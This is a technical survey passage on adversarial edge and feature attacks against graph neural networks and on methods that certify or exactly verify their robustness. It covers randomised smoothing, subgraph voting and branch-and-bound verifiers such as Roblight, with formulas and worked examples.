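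Greedy Brute Force works on any model and automatically accounts for every defence, because it tests flips on the defended model itself. It was the most effective targeted attack in their study, and PGD and Nettack rarely beat it. Since it is as greedy as Nettack, its advantage must come from scoring flips on the real model instead of estimating their effects. It can still miss effective pairs of flips, and it ignores some edges farther from the target. For example, an edge between a paper two steps from the target and one three steps away changes the nearer paper's degree, which slightly changes the weights that lead to the target.

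Two attacks from 2026 avoid gradients by solving a simplified problem with a formula. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, change the nodes' features and leave the edges alone. For a linear GCN with combined weights $W$, they look for the feature changes that alter the model's outputs most, with a limit $\gamma$ on the sum of the squared changes. The best solution is

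$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert \tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1} \rVert}\; w_1^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, $\tilde{D}$ is the matrix of edge counts from the GCN formula, and $w_1$ is the combination of features to which the weights respond most strongly. Each node's change is proportional to the square root of its count. A paper with a count of 9 therefore gets 1.5 times the change of a paper with a count of 4, and every paper changes in the same direction.

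Mafi and colleagues report that their attack, SepAttack, beat both Nettack and an attack based on integrated gradients in all 20 targeted comparisons on Cora and CiteSeer, and ran up to about 70 times faster than Nettack. The older attacks may therefore choose feature changes badly. The results provide little evidence about errors in edge gradients, because those errors don't arise for feature changes on a linear surrogate. SepAttack's successes also can't raise a lower bound on the worst case for edge flips, because the changed graphs belong to a different threat set.

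The same restriction applies to *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026), which adds new nodes to the graph and leaves the existing edges unchanged. The attacker queries the model once to get its outputs $Z$ for all nodes, then uses the entries of the main eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$ to set the strengths of the edges between new and old nodes. The method needs no gradients, model weights or surrogate model. Kohli and Sikdar report consistent drops in performance on several tasks, but note that suitable filtering of the input can prevent the worst effects. The attack shows that GNNs are also vulnerable to added nodes, but it does not show how many nodes the edge attacks missed.

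### Budgets, tuning and the choice of targets

Some differences between studies have nothing to do with how good the attacks are. They arise because the studies measure different quantities.

The clearest example is the attack budget, because a fixed budget makes high-degree nodes look safer than they are. In poisoning tests on the citation networks, Ngo and colleagues found misclassification rates of only 0.05 to 0.28 for high-degree nodes, even without a defence. They also grouped nodes by exact degree and averaged the results of three strong attacks with fixed weights. On Cora, the rate was 0.88 for nodes with one edge, 0.61 for nodes with five and 0.18 for nodes with 15. But all these attacks used at most five flips, whatever the node's degree. Early tests of Nettack and FGA had already shown how much a fixed budget favours high-degree nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues let the budget grow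 with the degree and found that the number of flips needed usually grows in proportion to it.

The victim model's settings also affect the result. Ngo and colleagues chose each model's number of layers, learning rate and other settings by its accuracy on validation data, as a company would before deploying a model. Compared with fixed settings, this changed misclassification rates by −16.4 to +19.1 points, with an average change of 5.2 points in either direction. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, and sometimes less vulnerable on PubMed. Mujkanovic and colleagues had instead tuned their defences for robustness. Different settings make different nodes vulnerable, so two studies of GNNGuard may report different results and both be correct.

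The choice of targets has caused more confusion. Many studies choose them as the 2018 Nettack experiment did, by classification margin and at random, which can leave out the nodes with the most edges. When Ngo and colleagues dropped the targets they had chosen by degree, misclassification rates rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by about 26 points for PR-BCD on PubMed with three edge flips. They conclude that studies that ignore degree overstate how fragile GNNs are.

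The percentage of nodes that an attack flips is a lower bound on vulnerability only for the nodes tested, and applying it to the whole graph can overstate vulnerability. Suppose a graph has 900 ordinary nodes, of which an attack can flip 60%, and 100 high-degree nodes, of which it can flip 10%. A test on only the ordinary nodes would give 60%, but attacking every node would flip 550 of the 1,000, or 55%.

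| Targets | Flipped | Share of targets | Projected to 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary nodes | 24 | 60% | 600 |
| 20 ordinary and 20 high-degree nodes | 14 | 35% | 350 |
| All 1,000 nodes | 550 | 55% | 550 |

The test on 40 ordinary nodes proves that at least 24 nodes are vulnerable. It doesn't prove the projected total of 600, and the attack would flip only 550. Adding many high-degree nodes to the sample would make the projection too low. The benchmark's sample is also unrepresentative, since 40 of its 50 targets have an extreme degree or margin. Only the ten random targets represent the rest of the correctly classified nodes.

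A random sample would correct the projection, but it would still estimate only how many nodes this attack can flip. If 700 of the 1,000 nodes are vulnerable, a reported rate of 60% understates the graph's vulnerability, which is 70%, even though it overstates how often the attack would succeed across the graph.

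## Certificates: proving that no allowed change works

Because testing every graph in the threat set usually takes too long, most certificates solve an easier problem that never overestimates the worst-case margin. For example, they may give the attacker extra freedom, such as letting it make half a change. If the margin stays positive against this stronger attacker, it also stays positive against the real one.

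A node that fails certification may still be robust, because the stronger attacker may have used a change that the real attacker can't make. If the node is robust, every attack on it will fail, so its status stays unknown until somebody finds a tighter certificate.

### Word changes and the ReLU step

The 2019 certificate by Zügner and Günnemann covers changes to the words in $X$ but not to the edges. The attacker may add or delete words in the target paper and in any paper within two steps of it, up to $q$ words per paper and $Q$ in total. Because the edges are fixed, the matrix $\hat{A}$ in the GCN formula is constant, and the margin would be a linear function of the words without the ReLU step.

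For each hidden unit, Zügner and Günnemann first calculate the lowest and highest input, $R$ and $S$, that any allowed change could produce. If both have the same sign, the ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, and both cases are linear. The difficult units are those whose input $x$ can be positive or negative. For these, the attacker may choose any output $h$ that satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge x, \qquad h \le \frac{S\,(x - R)}{S - R}.$$

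The true output always satisfies these conditions, so the attacker keeps that option and gains others. For instance, with $R = -1$ and $S = 1$, the true output for an input of 0 is 0, but the attacker may now choose any value up to 0.5.

This extra freedom can make the certificate fail for a robust node. Suppose the margin is 1.1, the attacker may add one word, and one hidden unit lowers the margin by its output. Word A raises the unit's input from −1 to 1. Word B raises it only to 0 but also lowers the margin by 0.7 through other units.

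| Word added | True output | True margin | Highest output allowed | Lowest margin allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The true margin never falls below 0.1, but the certificate's bound is −0.1.

Zügner and Günnemann also let the attacker change a word by a fraction. They prove that the relaxed problem always has an optimal solution made of whole changes, so allowing fractions does not loosen the bound. All the looseness comes from the ReLU step.

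The relaxed problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve, but solving one for every node and every rival class is slow. Duality offers a shortcut. Every linear minimisation problem has a partner, its dual, in which any permitted solution gives a number no higher than the minimum. The solution doesn't have to be the best one:

$$g(\Omega) \;\le\; \text{relaxed minimum} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case margin}.$$

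Here $\Omega$ contains one number between 0 and 1 for each difficult hidden unit, and $g(\Omega)$ is the value of the dual. If $g(\Omega)$ is positive for every rival class, the node is robust.

Once $\Omega$ is fixed, each possible word change has a known maximum damage, so the worst case is easy to find. Suppose the changes in one paper could do damage of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and those in another 0.35 and 0.1. With $q = 2$ and $Q = 3$, the attacker takes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35, for a total of 1.25. If the bound without changes is 1.4, the margin can't fall below 0.15.

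Zügner and Günnemann can search for the best $\Omega$ by gradient ascent or use a default value. The default takes about as much computation as running the GNN once per class on the target's neighbourhood. It hardly weakens the result, lowering the average number of word changes they can certify by 0.54 on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed.

The same calculation produces an attack. The most damaging changes on the list form an allowed set, and running the exact GCN on them shows whether they flip the prediction. In the example with words A and B, changing word B would give a true margin of 0.4, so the prediction would not flip and the node would remain undecided.

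Zügner and Günnemann let the attacker change up to 1% of the vocabulary in each paper, which is about 29 words on Cora-ML. With the attacker limited to 12 changes in total, they proved that 54% of the nodes on Cora-ML were robust and about a quarter were not, leaving roughly a fifth undecided. On Citeseer, they proved 17% robust and about two-thirds non-robust, so the low share of certified nodes there is due more to the GCN's lack of robustness than to the certificate's limits. The undecided share never exceeded 30% on any of the three graphs at any budget.

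They also used the bound to train more robust models. The training loss penalizes any node whose bound falls below a target, which corresponds to a worst-case probability of 90% for the correct class on labelled nodes and 60% for the predicted class on unlabelled nodes. The table shows the effect on GCNs with a budget of 12 changes.

| Graph | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes |
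|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 0.83 before and after |
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 0.67 before, 0.68 after |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 0.86 before and after |

After training on the bound, some nodes that Zügner and Günnemann had proved non-robust became provably robust, so the training made the model safer at those nodes and didn't only tighten the bound. These results don't cover edge attacks, because the threat set contains no edge changes.

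### Edge changes in PageRank models

Edge changes are harder to certify in a GCN because they alter $\hat{A}$ itself, which multiplies hidden values that also depend on the edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid these products by choosing models in which the edges matter only through PageRank. Their main model, π-PPNP, computes class scores $H$ from each paper's own words and averages them, using personalised PageRank as the weight $\pi_{vu}$ of paper $u$ in the prediction for $v$. The random walker follows an edge with probability 0.85 at each step and otherwise jumps back to $v$. The margin between the reference class and a rival class $c$ is then

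$$\sum_u \pi_{vu}(A')\left(H_{u,c^*} - H_{u,c}\right).$$

The class scores don't depend on the edges, so an attacker can only change where the walker goes. The method also covers label propagation and feature propagation, which averages the papers' words and then applies a linear classifier.

Suppose first that the attacker may change a limited number of outgoing edges at each node, with no limit on the total. Bojchevski and Günnemann solve this problem with policy iteration, a method for planning sequences of decisions. For the current graph, they calculate a value $x_j$ for every node $j$, which measures how much a walker starting there helps the attacker in the long run. A flip from node $i$ to node $j$ gets the score

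$$(1 - 2A_{ij})\left(x_j - \bar{x}_i\right),$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value of the nodes that $i$ currently links to, and $A_{ij}$ comes from the original graph. Each node makes its highest-scoring flips, up to its own limit and only if the scores are positive. The method then recalculates the values and chooses all the flips again, until nothing changes.

To see why the repetition matters, take a node with links to three nodes whose values are 2, 0.5 and −1. The attacker may either insert an edge to a node with value 3 or delete the edge to the −1 node. (For simplicity, the other nodes' values stay the same.)

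| Round | Average at the start | Score for inserting | Score for deleting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Insert |
| 2 | 1.125 | 1.875 | 2.125 | Delete |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 | Delete |

A greedy attack with the same scores would have made the insertion and stopped at an average of 1.125. Policy iteration undoes the insertion and reaches 1.25, the best possible result here. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that policy iteration always finds the optimum when only the per-node limits apply.

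The best edges at a node depend on where the walker can go next, not on where it started. For each pair of classes, a single changed graph is therefore the worst case for every node. Cora-ML has seven classes, so 49 runs are enough for the whole graph. Even when the attacker controlled 10,000 edges, the method needed only a few rounds and finished within seconds.

The method proves every node either robust or vulnerable, but a proof of vulnerability may not apply to an undirected graph. The certificate treats each direction of an edge separately, so it allows attacks that create one-way links, which an undirected graph can't contain. A node proved robust is still robust when the attacker must change both directions together, but a node proved vulnerable may be vulnerable only to attacks that need one-way links.

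The choice of limits also affects how to read the results. Bojchevski and Günnemann let the attacker change $\max(d - 11 + s, 0)$ edges at a node with $d$ edges, where $s$ is the strength of the attack. At $s = 10$, the attacker can change all but one of a node's edges. At $s = 6$, it cannot change any edges at nodes with five or fewer, which include many of the papers in a citation network. As expected, more nodes are robust when the attacker can only delete edges than when it can also add them.

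A limit on the total number of flips makes the exact problem hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann relax it into a linear program. In the relaxed problem, a flip at node $i$ uses up only

$$\frac{\text{visits to } i}{\text{highest possible visits to } i}$$

of one unit of the budget. If the walker spends 2% of its time at a node and could spend at most 8% there under the per-node limits, a flip at that node costs a quarter of a unit, so the attacker could make four flips for the price of one. The resulting bound is valid but can be too pessimistic. When it is negative, they apply the edge changes from the relaxed solution to a real graph and check whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the node is undecided.

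A 2020 certificate by Zügner and Günnemann handles edge changes for GCNs. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) says that this certificate relies on limits on the changes at each node, and that its guarantees are looser when only the total number of changes is limited.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any GNN because it uses only the model's predictions. It certifies only the majority vote over those predictions on many randomly altered copies of the graph, so an attacker may still be able to change the prediction of the model itself.

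The simplest noise flips whether each pair of nodes is connected, with the same probability for every pair, but this adds too many edges to a sparse graph. On Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a probability of 1% would add about 28 random edges per node, while the average node has about six real ones. They therefore delete each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and insert each absent edge with a much smaller probability $p_+$. In one experiment on the same graph, they used $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.00002$, which deletes about 3,400 of the 8,416 edges in each copy and inserts about 90.

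The guarantee comes from the overlap between noisy copies of the original graph and noisy copies of the attacked graph. The calculation is shortest if the noise only deletes edges, so that $p_+ = 0$. Let $p$ be the share of votes for the winning class on the original graph, and suppose the attacker deletes $r$ edges. A noisy copy of the original graph lacks all $r$ of these edges with probability $p_-^r$, and such copies are indistinguishable from noisy copies of the attacked graph. In the worst case, all the votes for other classes came from these copies, so the winning class keeps a share of at least

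$$1 - \frac{1 - p}{p_-^r}.$$

Now suppose the attacker inserts $r$ edges. The noise deletes all of them again with probability $p_-^r$, which gives a noisy copy of the original graph. In the worst case, the class gets no votes on any other copy, so its share is at least

$$p \cdot p_-^r.$$

The prediction stays the same as long as the share stays above one half. With $p_- = 0.8$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed shares are as follows.

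| Flips $r$ | Guaranteed share after deletions | Guaranteed share after insertions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 17 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The certificate covers 17 deletions but only three insertions. Even a unanimous vote couldn't certify a fourth insertion, because the chance that the noise deletes all four inserted edges is only $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. More deletion noise would help, but the copies already keep only a fifth of the real edges, so a paper with five citations has one left on average.

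When $p_+$ is above zero, Bojchevski and colleagues group the noisy copies by how many of the attacker's flipped pairs the noise also flipped. An attack with $r_a$ insertions and $r_d$ deletions gives $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups. The attack changes the probability of every copy in a group by the same factor. They then assume that the votes for the winning class came from the groups that become rarest. The number of groups doesn't depend on the size of the graph, whereas an earlier method could require on the order of $n^4$ groups for a graph with $n$ nodes.

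Treating insertions and deletions separately can greatly increase the number of changes certified. For changes to the words in a GCN's input, noise with a single flip probability of 0.1 certified an average of 2.03 changes per node. With 80% deletion noise and 1% insertion noise, the average rose to 12.65 deleted words or 4.94 added ones. Edge changes were generally harder to certify, and inserted edges were the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested is really robust, especially to edge changes.

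A guarantee that covers only deletions can still protect against an attacker who inserts edges. If the graph already contains inserted edges, deleting them would restore the clean graph, so a certificate for deletions on the corrupted graph guarantees that the prediction on the clean graph is the same. Bojchevski and colleagues consider this useful because inserting edges is often easier for an attacker than removing them.

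Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, use one flip probability for all pairs of nodes and allow the attacker to change only edges at the target. They report certified accuracy, which is the share of test nodes for which the vote is correct and the certificate covers the given number of flips. On Cora, their smoothed GCN reached 55% with five flips, 50% with ten and 49% with 15. An ordinary GCN classifies about 80% of Cora's nodes correctly without an attack, so certified accuracy is about 25 percentage points lower even at five flips.

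The noise is a likely reason. At their default setting, each pair of nodes keeps its status with probability 0.7, so a target on Cora gains about 810 random neighbours in every copy and loses 30% of its real ones. At a probability of 0.5, certified accuracy no longer depended on the number of flips because, as Wang, Jia and colleagues point out, the vote had stopped using the target's edges, much as GNNGuard stopped using edges on Chameleon.

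Wang, Jia and colleagues also prove that their certificate is tight, meaning no method can certify more flips from the vote shares alone. For any larger number of flips, some model with the same vote shares would lose its majority or tie. But that model may be very different from the GNN in use, so a node without a certificate may still be robust. A tighter certificate would have to use information about the GNN itself, which they suggest as future work.

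Researchers can't compute the vote shares exactly because there are too many possible noisy graphs, so they estimate them from a sample and use a cautious lower limit for the winning class. Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million samples for a confidence level of 99%, which means that up to ten of 1,000 certificates could be invalid on average. Wang, Jia and colleagues used 99.9% and found that more samples gave better certificates, since the lower limit moves closer to the true share.

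### Splitting the graph and voting

A vote can also give a guarantee without random sampling. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides the graph into $T$ subgraphs and uses a hash function to assign each edge to exactly one of them. It joins the numbers of the edge's two nodes into one string, hashes the string with a function such as MD5, and divides the result by $T$. The remainder determines the edge's subgraph. Every subgraph contains all the nodes and their features but only the edges assigned to it. The model then predicts a class on each subgraph, and the most common class is the final prediction.

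The assignment depends only on the edge's own endpoints, so inserting or deleting one edge doesn't move any of the others. Each edge flip therefore changes one subgraph and at most one vote. If the winning class has $y_1$ votes and the runner-up has $y_2$, the result can withstand

$$\left\lfloor \frac{y_1 - y_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

flips, counting a tie as a loss.

Suppose there are 60 subgraphs, and the vote is 41 to 12 with seven votes for other classes. In the worst case, each flip moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead of 29 by two. After 14 flips, the score is at worst 27 to 26, but a fifteenth could make it 26 to 27. The certificate therefore guarantees the prediction for up to 14 flips anywhere in the graph. The guarantee is certain, but like the others it can be pessimistic, because many flips won't change any votes.

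Li and Wang's method also covers attackers who add nodes, delete nodes and change node features. Adding a node is a problem for the scheme described so far, because the new node's edges could be spread over hundreds of subgraphs. Assigning each node to a single subgraph would prevent this, but then every node would receive only one vote. Li and Wang instead split each undirected edge into two directed ones and put all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. An added node can then affect only one vote, no matter how many edges it has, while an ordinary node still appears in all the subgraphs. They derive the same bound as before for edge flips.

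Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% for node classification with 200 changes. That is far more than smoothing achieves, and the way the votes are counted may explain why. To withstand 200 flips, the winner needs a lead of about 400 votes, so there must be at least 400 subgraphs. A paper with five citations has edges in at most five of them. In the other 395 or more, it is isolated, so an ordinary GNN can use only the paper's own words. These votes are all the same, and they far outnumber the rest.

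For nodes with few edges, the vote is close to a classifier that ignores the graph. The guarantee is valid, and it is useful if the features alone are enough to classify the nodes well. But it doesn't show that a model can rely on citations and also resist 200 changes to them. With fewer subgraphs, the edges would have more influence, but the certificate would cover fewer flips.

The voting scheme comes from an earlier method, GNNCert, which classifies whole graphs and doesn't cover added nodes. Li and Wang tested AGNNCert on a network of Amazon products with two million nodes and 51 million edges and described the extra computation as acceptable.

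### One shared change for all nodes

The collective certificate by Schuchardt and colleagues combines per-node certificates into a bound that holds when all nodes face the same change to the graph. It uses the fact that a GNN's prediction for a node depends only on nearby nodes.

Suppose a graph consists of 125 separate groups of eight papers, and each prediction is provably safe from up to four word changes in its own group. An attacker can make up to ten changes. When each paper is considered alone, none has a certificate for ten changes, because the attacker could make all ten in that paper's group. But the attacker can make five or more changes in at most two groups at once, which hold 16 papers, so at least 984 of the 1,000 predictions stay the same.

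In a real graph the neighbourhoods overlap. Let $r_v$ be the number of changes that node $v$ can provably withstand, $N(v)$ the nodes that affect its prediction, and $b_u$ the number of changes the attacker makes at node $u$. The number of predictions that one shared change can alter is at most

$$\max_{b} \sum_v \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{u \in N(v)} b_u > r_v\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_u b_u \le \Delta.$$

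This is an optimisation over how to spread the budget. Relaxing it to allow fractions cannot lower the maximum, so the bound stays valid. The argument fails for inserted edges, because a new edge can connect two distant parts of the graph and enlarge $N(v)$.

### Certificates for poisoned training data

A certificate against poisoning has to cover the training process as well as the trained model.

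One approach uses the neural tangent kernel. When a very wide network trains by gradient descent, its predictions come close to those of a kernel method, which labels a new node by combining the labels of known nodes, weighted by their similarity to it. For some training losses, simple equations describe the trained kernel model. Adding these equations as constraints on the attacker's problem turns the two-level poisoning problem into a single optimisation. The resulting certificates cover changes to the training features or labels but not edge flips, so they give no upper bound on the damage from an attack like Metattack. Their guarantees also apply to infinitely wide networks, which an ordinary GCN with a few dozen hidden units only approximates.

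Voting doesn't require this approximation. PGNNCert (2025) extends the idea behind AGNNCert to training data by splitting the training graph and training a separate model on each part. If a changed edge belongs to only one part, it can change only one model's vote. The same arithmetic then applies, so a 41 to 12 vote would withstand 14 poisoned edges. Training many models takes more computation than running one model many times, and each model learns from only a small share of the edges.

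### Comparing the certificates

The main methods' results are hard to compare because the threat sets differ, and for the voting methods the model differs too. In the table, "certain" means the guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling.

| Method | Certified model | Allowed changes | Guarantee | Reported result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU relaxation, Zügner and Günnemann | GCN | Words, with limits per node and in total | Certain, with some nodes undecided | 54% of nodes at 12 changes (Cora-ML) | About one model run per class for each node |
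| PageRank with per-node limits, Bojchevski and Günnemann | π-PPNP, label and feature propagation | Outgoing edges | Exact | No undecided nodes | Seconds with 10,000 changeable edges |
| PageRank with a total limit, Bojchevski and Günnemann | The same | Outgoing edges | Certain, with some nodes undecided | More certified nodes than with per-node limits alone | One linear program per node and rival class |
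| Smoothing with separate noise, Bojchevski and colleagues | Vote over noisy copies, any GNN | Words, edges or both | 99% confidence | Average of 12.65 deleted or 4.94 added words per node | One million model runs |
| Smoothing with one flip probability, Wang, Jia and colleagues | Vote over noisy copies, any GNN | Edges at the target | 99.9% confidence | Certified accuracy of 0.49 at 15 flips (Cora) | 50,000 model runs |
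| Splitting and voting, Li and Wang | Vote over subgraphs, any GNN | Edges, nodes and features | Certain | Certified accuracy of about 70% at 200 changes | One model run per subgraph |

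## Exact verification and the gap that remains

The ReLU certificate leaves some nodes undecided because it gives the attacker options that the real network doesn't allow. An exact verifier starts from a similar relaxed problem but splits it into smaller cases until none of those options remain. For each node, it either finds an allowed graph that changes the prediction, proves that none exists, or runs out of time and leaves the node undecided. The problem is NP-complete in general, so timeouts are hard to avoid on larger models.

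### Turning the network into constraints

In *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the network and the threat set as a mixed-integer program, which is a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Take one edge that the attacker may flip. Let $a$ be 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $x$ be the neighbour's hidden value, which lies somewhere between known bounds $l$ and $u$. The neighbour contributes $z = ax$. A product of two unknowns isn't linear, but four linear inequalities have the same effect:

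$$l\,a \le z \le u\,a, \qquad x - u(1-a) \le z \le x - l(1-a).$$

If $a = 0$, the first pair forces $z$ to be 0. If $a = 1$, the second pair forces $z$ to equal $x$.

A ReLU unit needs a similar switch. Let $y$ be its input, with bounds $L$ and $U$ on either side of zero, let $h$ be its output, and let $s$ be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge y, \qquad h \le U s, \qquad h \le y - L(1-s).$$

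With $s = 0$ the output must be 0, and with $s = 1$ it must equal the input. Another inequality limits the number of flips to the budget, and a final one requires some rival class to score at least as high as the original class. Any solution that satisfies all the constraints is a successful attack, so the node is robust if no solution exists.

The solver begins by letting the switches take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For a unit whose input ranges from −1 to 1, setting $s$ to 0.5 permits an output of 0.5 at an input of 0. The real unit can't produce that output, and allowing it made the certificate fail in the example with words A and B. The verifier would then split the problem into two cases. The lowest margin is 0.4 with the unit off, from adding word B, and 0.1 with the unit on, from adding word A. Both are positive, so the node is robust,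 although the certificate's bound was −0.1.

This procedure is called branch and bound. If the relaxed margin in a case is positive, the solver drops that case and all its subcases. Otherwise it picks another switch or edge and splits again. At worst, each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of cases.

### How bounds shorten the search

The search is faster when the bounds on hidden values are tight. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives an example in which a node takes the mean of its neighbours' values and the attacker may flip one edge.

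| Neighbour | Edge | Range of value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present, and the attacker can't delete it | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | Present | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | Present | 3 to 5 |
| 4 | Absent | −3 to 4 |
| 5 | Absent | −2 to 2 |

If the bound ignores the budget, the attacker can delete the edges to neighbours 2 and 3 and insert edges to 4 and 5, so the lowest possible mean is $(0 - 3 - 2)/3 = -1.67$. With only one flip, the worst choice is to insert the edge to neighbour 4, which gives $(0 + 2 + 3 - 3)/4 = 0.5$. If this mean is the input to a ReLU unit, the one-flip bound shows that the unit is always on, so the solver never has to split into on and off cases for it.

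The bounds can tighten further during the search. Once the solver has fixed the edge to neighbour 2 as deleted, the budget is used up and the mean must lie between 1.5 and 3. Hojny and colleagues call this aggressive tightening, as opposed to static tightening, which computes the bounds once in advance. In their example, the bounds on a hidden value are −9 and 9 without the budget, −4 and 9 with it, and −1 and 4 after the solver has fixed four edges.

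Even good bounds loosen with depth, because each layer adds up uncertain values from the one before. For a model on Cora that sums over neighbours, Liu and colleagues found that when the attacker could delete one edge, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds grew from 0.58 after the first layer to 7.5 after the second and 92 after the third. Wide ranges leave more switches undecided, which helps explain why exact verifiers can handle only a few layers.

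Tightening also takes time, and it doesn't always make solving faster. On ENZYMES, a set of 600 small biochemical graphs, static tightening cut the average solving time from 606 to 231 seconds under the strictest per-node limits that Hojny and colleagues tested. But on individual nodes of Cora, the version without it was fastest. They also tried a more thorough method that solves a linear program for every bound. On 44 robust graphs, it took an average of 6,045 seconds to compute the bounds and reduced the solving time only from 336 to 332 seconds.

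### Three verifiers

Hojny and colleagues' program, SCIP-MPNN, verifies GNNs that sum values over each node's neighbours. They tested it on GraphSAGE, a model that applies one set of weights to a node's own values and another to its neighbours' combined values. In their two-layer test on Cora and CiteSeer, the attacker could delete up to ten edges in total and up to five at any one node. For every node in both graphs, SCIP-MPNN determined whether such an attack could change the model's prediction, taking well under a second per node on average.

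GNNEV, the verifier that Liu and colleagues built, also supports models that take the mean or the maximum over neighbours. To save time, it encodes the network backwards, starting with only the last layer and letting the values from the layer before vary freely within their bounds. If no attack exists even then, the node is robust and GNNEV can stop. If the solver finds a solution, that solution may rely on hidden values that no real graph produces, so GNNEV adds the previous layer and tries again. Only a solution to the full network counts as an attack. The saving is moderate. On Cora with a budget of two deletions, the average time for the sum model fell from 9.2 to 7.8 seconds.

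Roblight, by Lu and colleagues, dispenses with general-purpose solvers. It keeps a partly decided graph, in which some edges are still open, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the model on the graph with every open edge left as it was originally. If the prediction has changed, return this graph as an attack.
2. Compute bounds on the final scores over all the graphs that are still possible. If the original class is certain to win, drop this branch.
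3. Otherwise, pick an open edge, preferably one close to the target, and search both options, starting with the flip.

When the budget runs out, only one graph remains, so running the model settles the matter.

Roblight gets tighter bounds by applying the weights before it combines the neighbours. Suppose a neighbour has the values 1 and 1, the weights are 1 and −1, and the edge may or may not exist. Combining first gives two sums that could each range from 0 to 1, so their difference seems to range from −1 to 1. Applying the weights first shows that the neighbour contributes 0 whether or not the edge exists. This order works for sums and means but not for maximums, which is why Roblight is slowest on models that take the maximum.

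Lu and colleagues measure how much Roblight has to search with an exponent, $\alpha$. If the attacker can choose from $n$ edges to flip, a full search needs about $2^{n+1}$ steps, and Roblight needs $2^{\alpha(n+1)}$. On Cora, $\alpha$ averaged 0.29 for the sum model with a budget of ten, among the cases that every version of the program could solve. At that value, 20 edges would take about 70 steps instead of two million. The number of steps still grows exponentially with $n$, but much more slowly.

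The table summarises how each team tested its own program.

| | SCIP-MPNN | GNNEV | Roblight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of combining neighbours | Sum | Sum, maximum, mean | Sum, maximum, mean |
| Layers | 2 for nodes, 3 for whole graphs | 3 | 4 |
| Flips, classifying nodes | Deletions | Deletions, or insertions from a small sample | Deletions |
| Flips, classifying whole graphs | Both | Deletions, or insertions from a small sample | Both |
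| Budget for nodes | 10 | 1 to 50 | 1 to 10 |
| Node datasets | Cora, CiteSeer | Cora, CiteSeer, Amazon, Yelp | Cora, CiteSeer, Cornell, Texas, Wisconsin |
| Graph datasets | MUTAG, ENZYMES | MUTAG, ENZYMES | MUTAG, ENZYMES |
| Time limit per node | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Solved on Cora, sum model | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Average time on Cora, sum model | 0.10 to 0.46 seconds | 5 to 8 seconds | 0.22 seconds |

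The times in this table come from different computers and models, so they can't be used to rank the programs. Lu and colleagues ran all three programs on the same four-layer models with the same five-minute limit. The next table gives the share of cases each program solved on Cora, where a case is one node with a budget of 1, 2, 5 or 10 deletions. The average times, in brackets, cover only solved cases.

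| Model | Rival classes checked | Roblight | GNNEV | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | One | 99.8% (0.36 s) | 69.3% (27 s) | 82.3% (54 s) |
| Sum | All | 99.9% (0.22 s) | 75.0% (23 s) | – |
| Maximum | All | 99.8% (0.36 s) | 65.5% (94 s) | – |
| Mean | All | 100% (0.11 s) | 69.0% (24 s) | – |

Roblight is clearly the fastest, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it outperforms GNNEV. The averages leave out unsolved cases, which makes the slower programs look better than they are. If every unsolved case counted as the full 300 seconds, GNNEV's average for the mean model would rise from 24 to about 110 seconds.

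The ranking of the other two is less certain. On three-layer networks, Liu and colleagues found GNNEV faster than SCIP-MPNN for nearly all nodes of Cora, but on four-layer networks SCIP-MPNN solved more cases. The two studies ran SCIP-MPNN with different underlying solvers, which may explain part of the reversal.

### Exact numbers of vulnerable nodes

Roblight can also find the largest number of deletions that a node withstands. Lu and colleagues computed this for each of Cora's 2,708 nodes, with a limit of ten minutes per node. Adding up their results gives the number of vulnerable nodes at each budget.

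| Deletions allowed | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 529 | 535 |
| 2 | 929 | 859 | 891 |
| 5 | 1,234 | 1,156 | 1,247 |
| 10 | 1,244 | 1,170 | 1,283 |
| Undecided | 17 | 18 | 2 |

For the sum model, between 580 and 597 nodes are vulnerable to a single deletion. An attack alone could have given only the lower bound, and a certificate alone only the upper bound.

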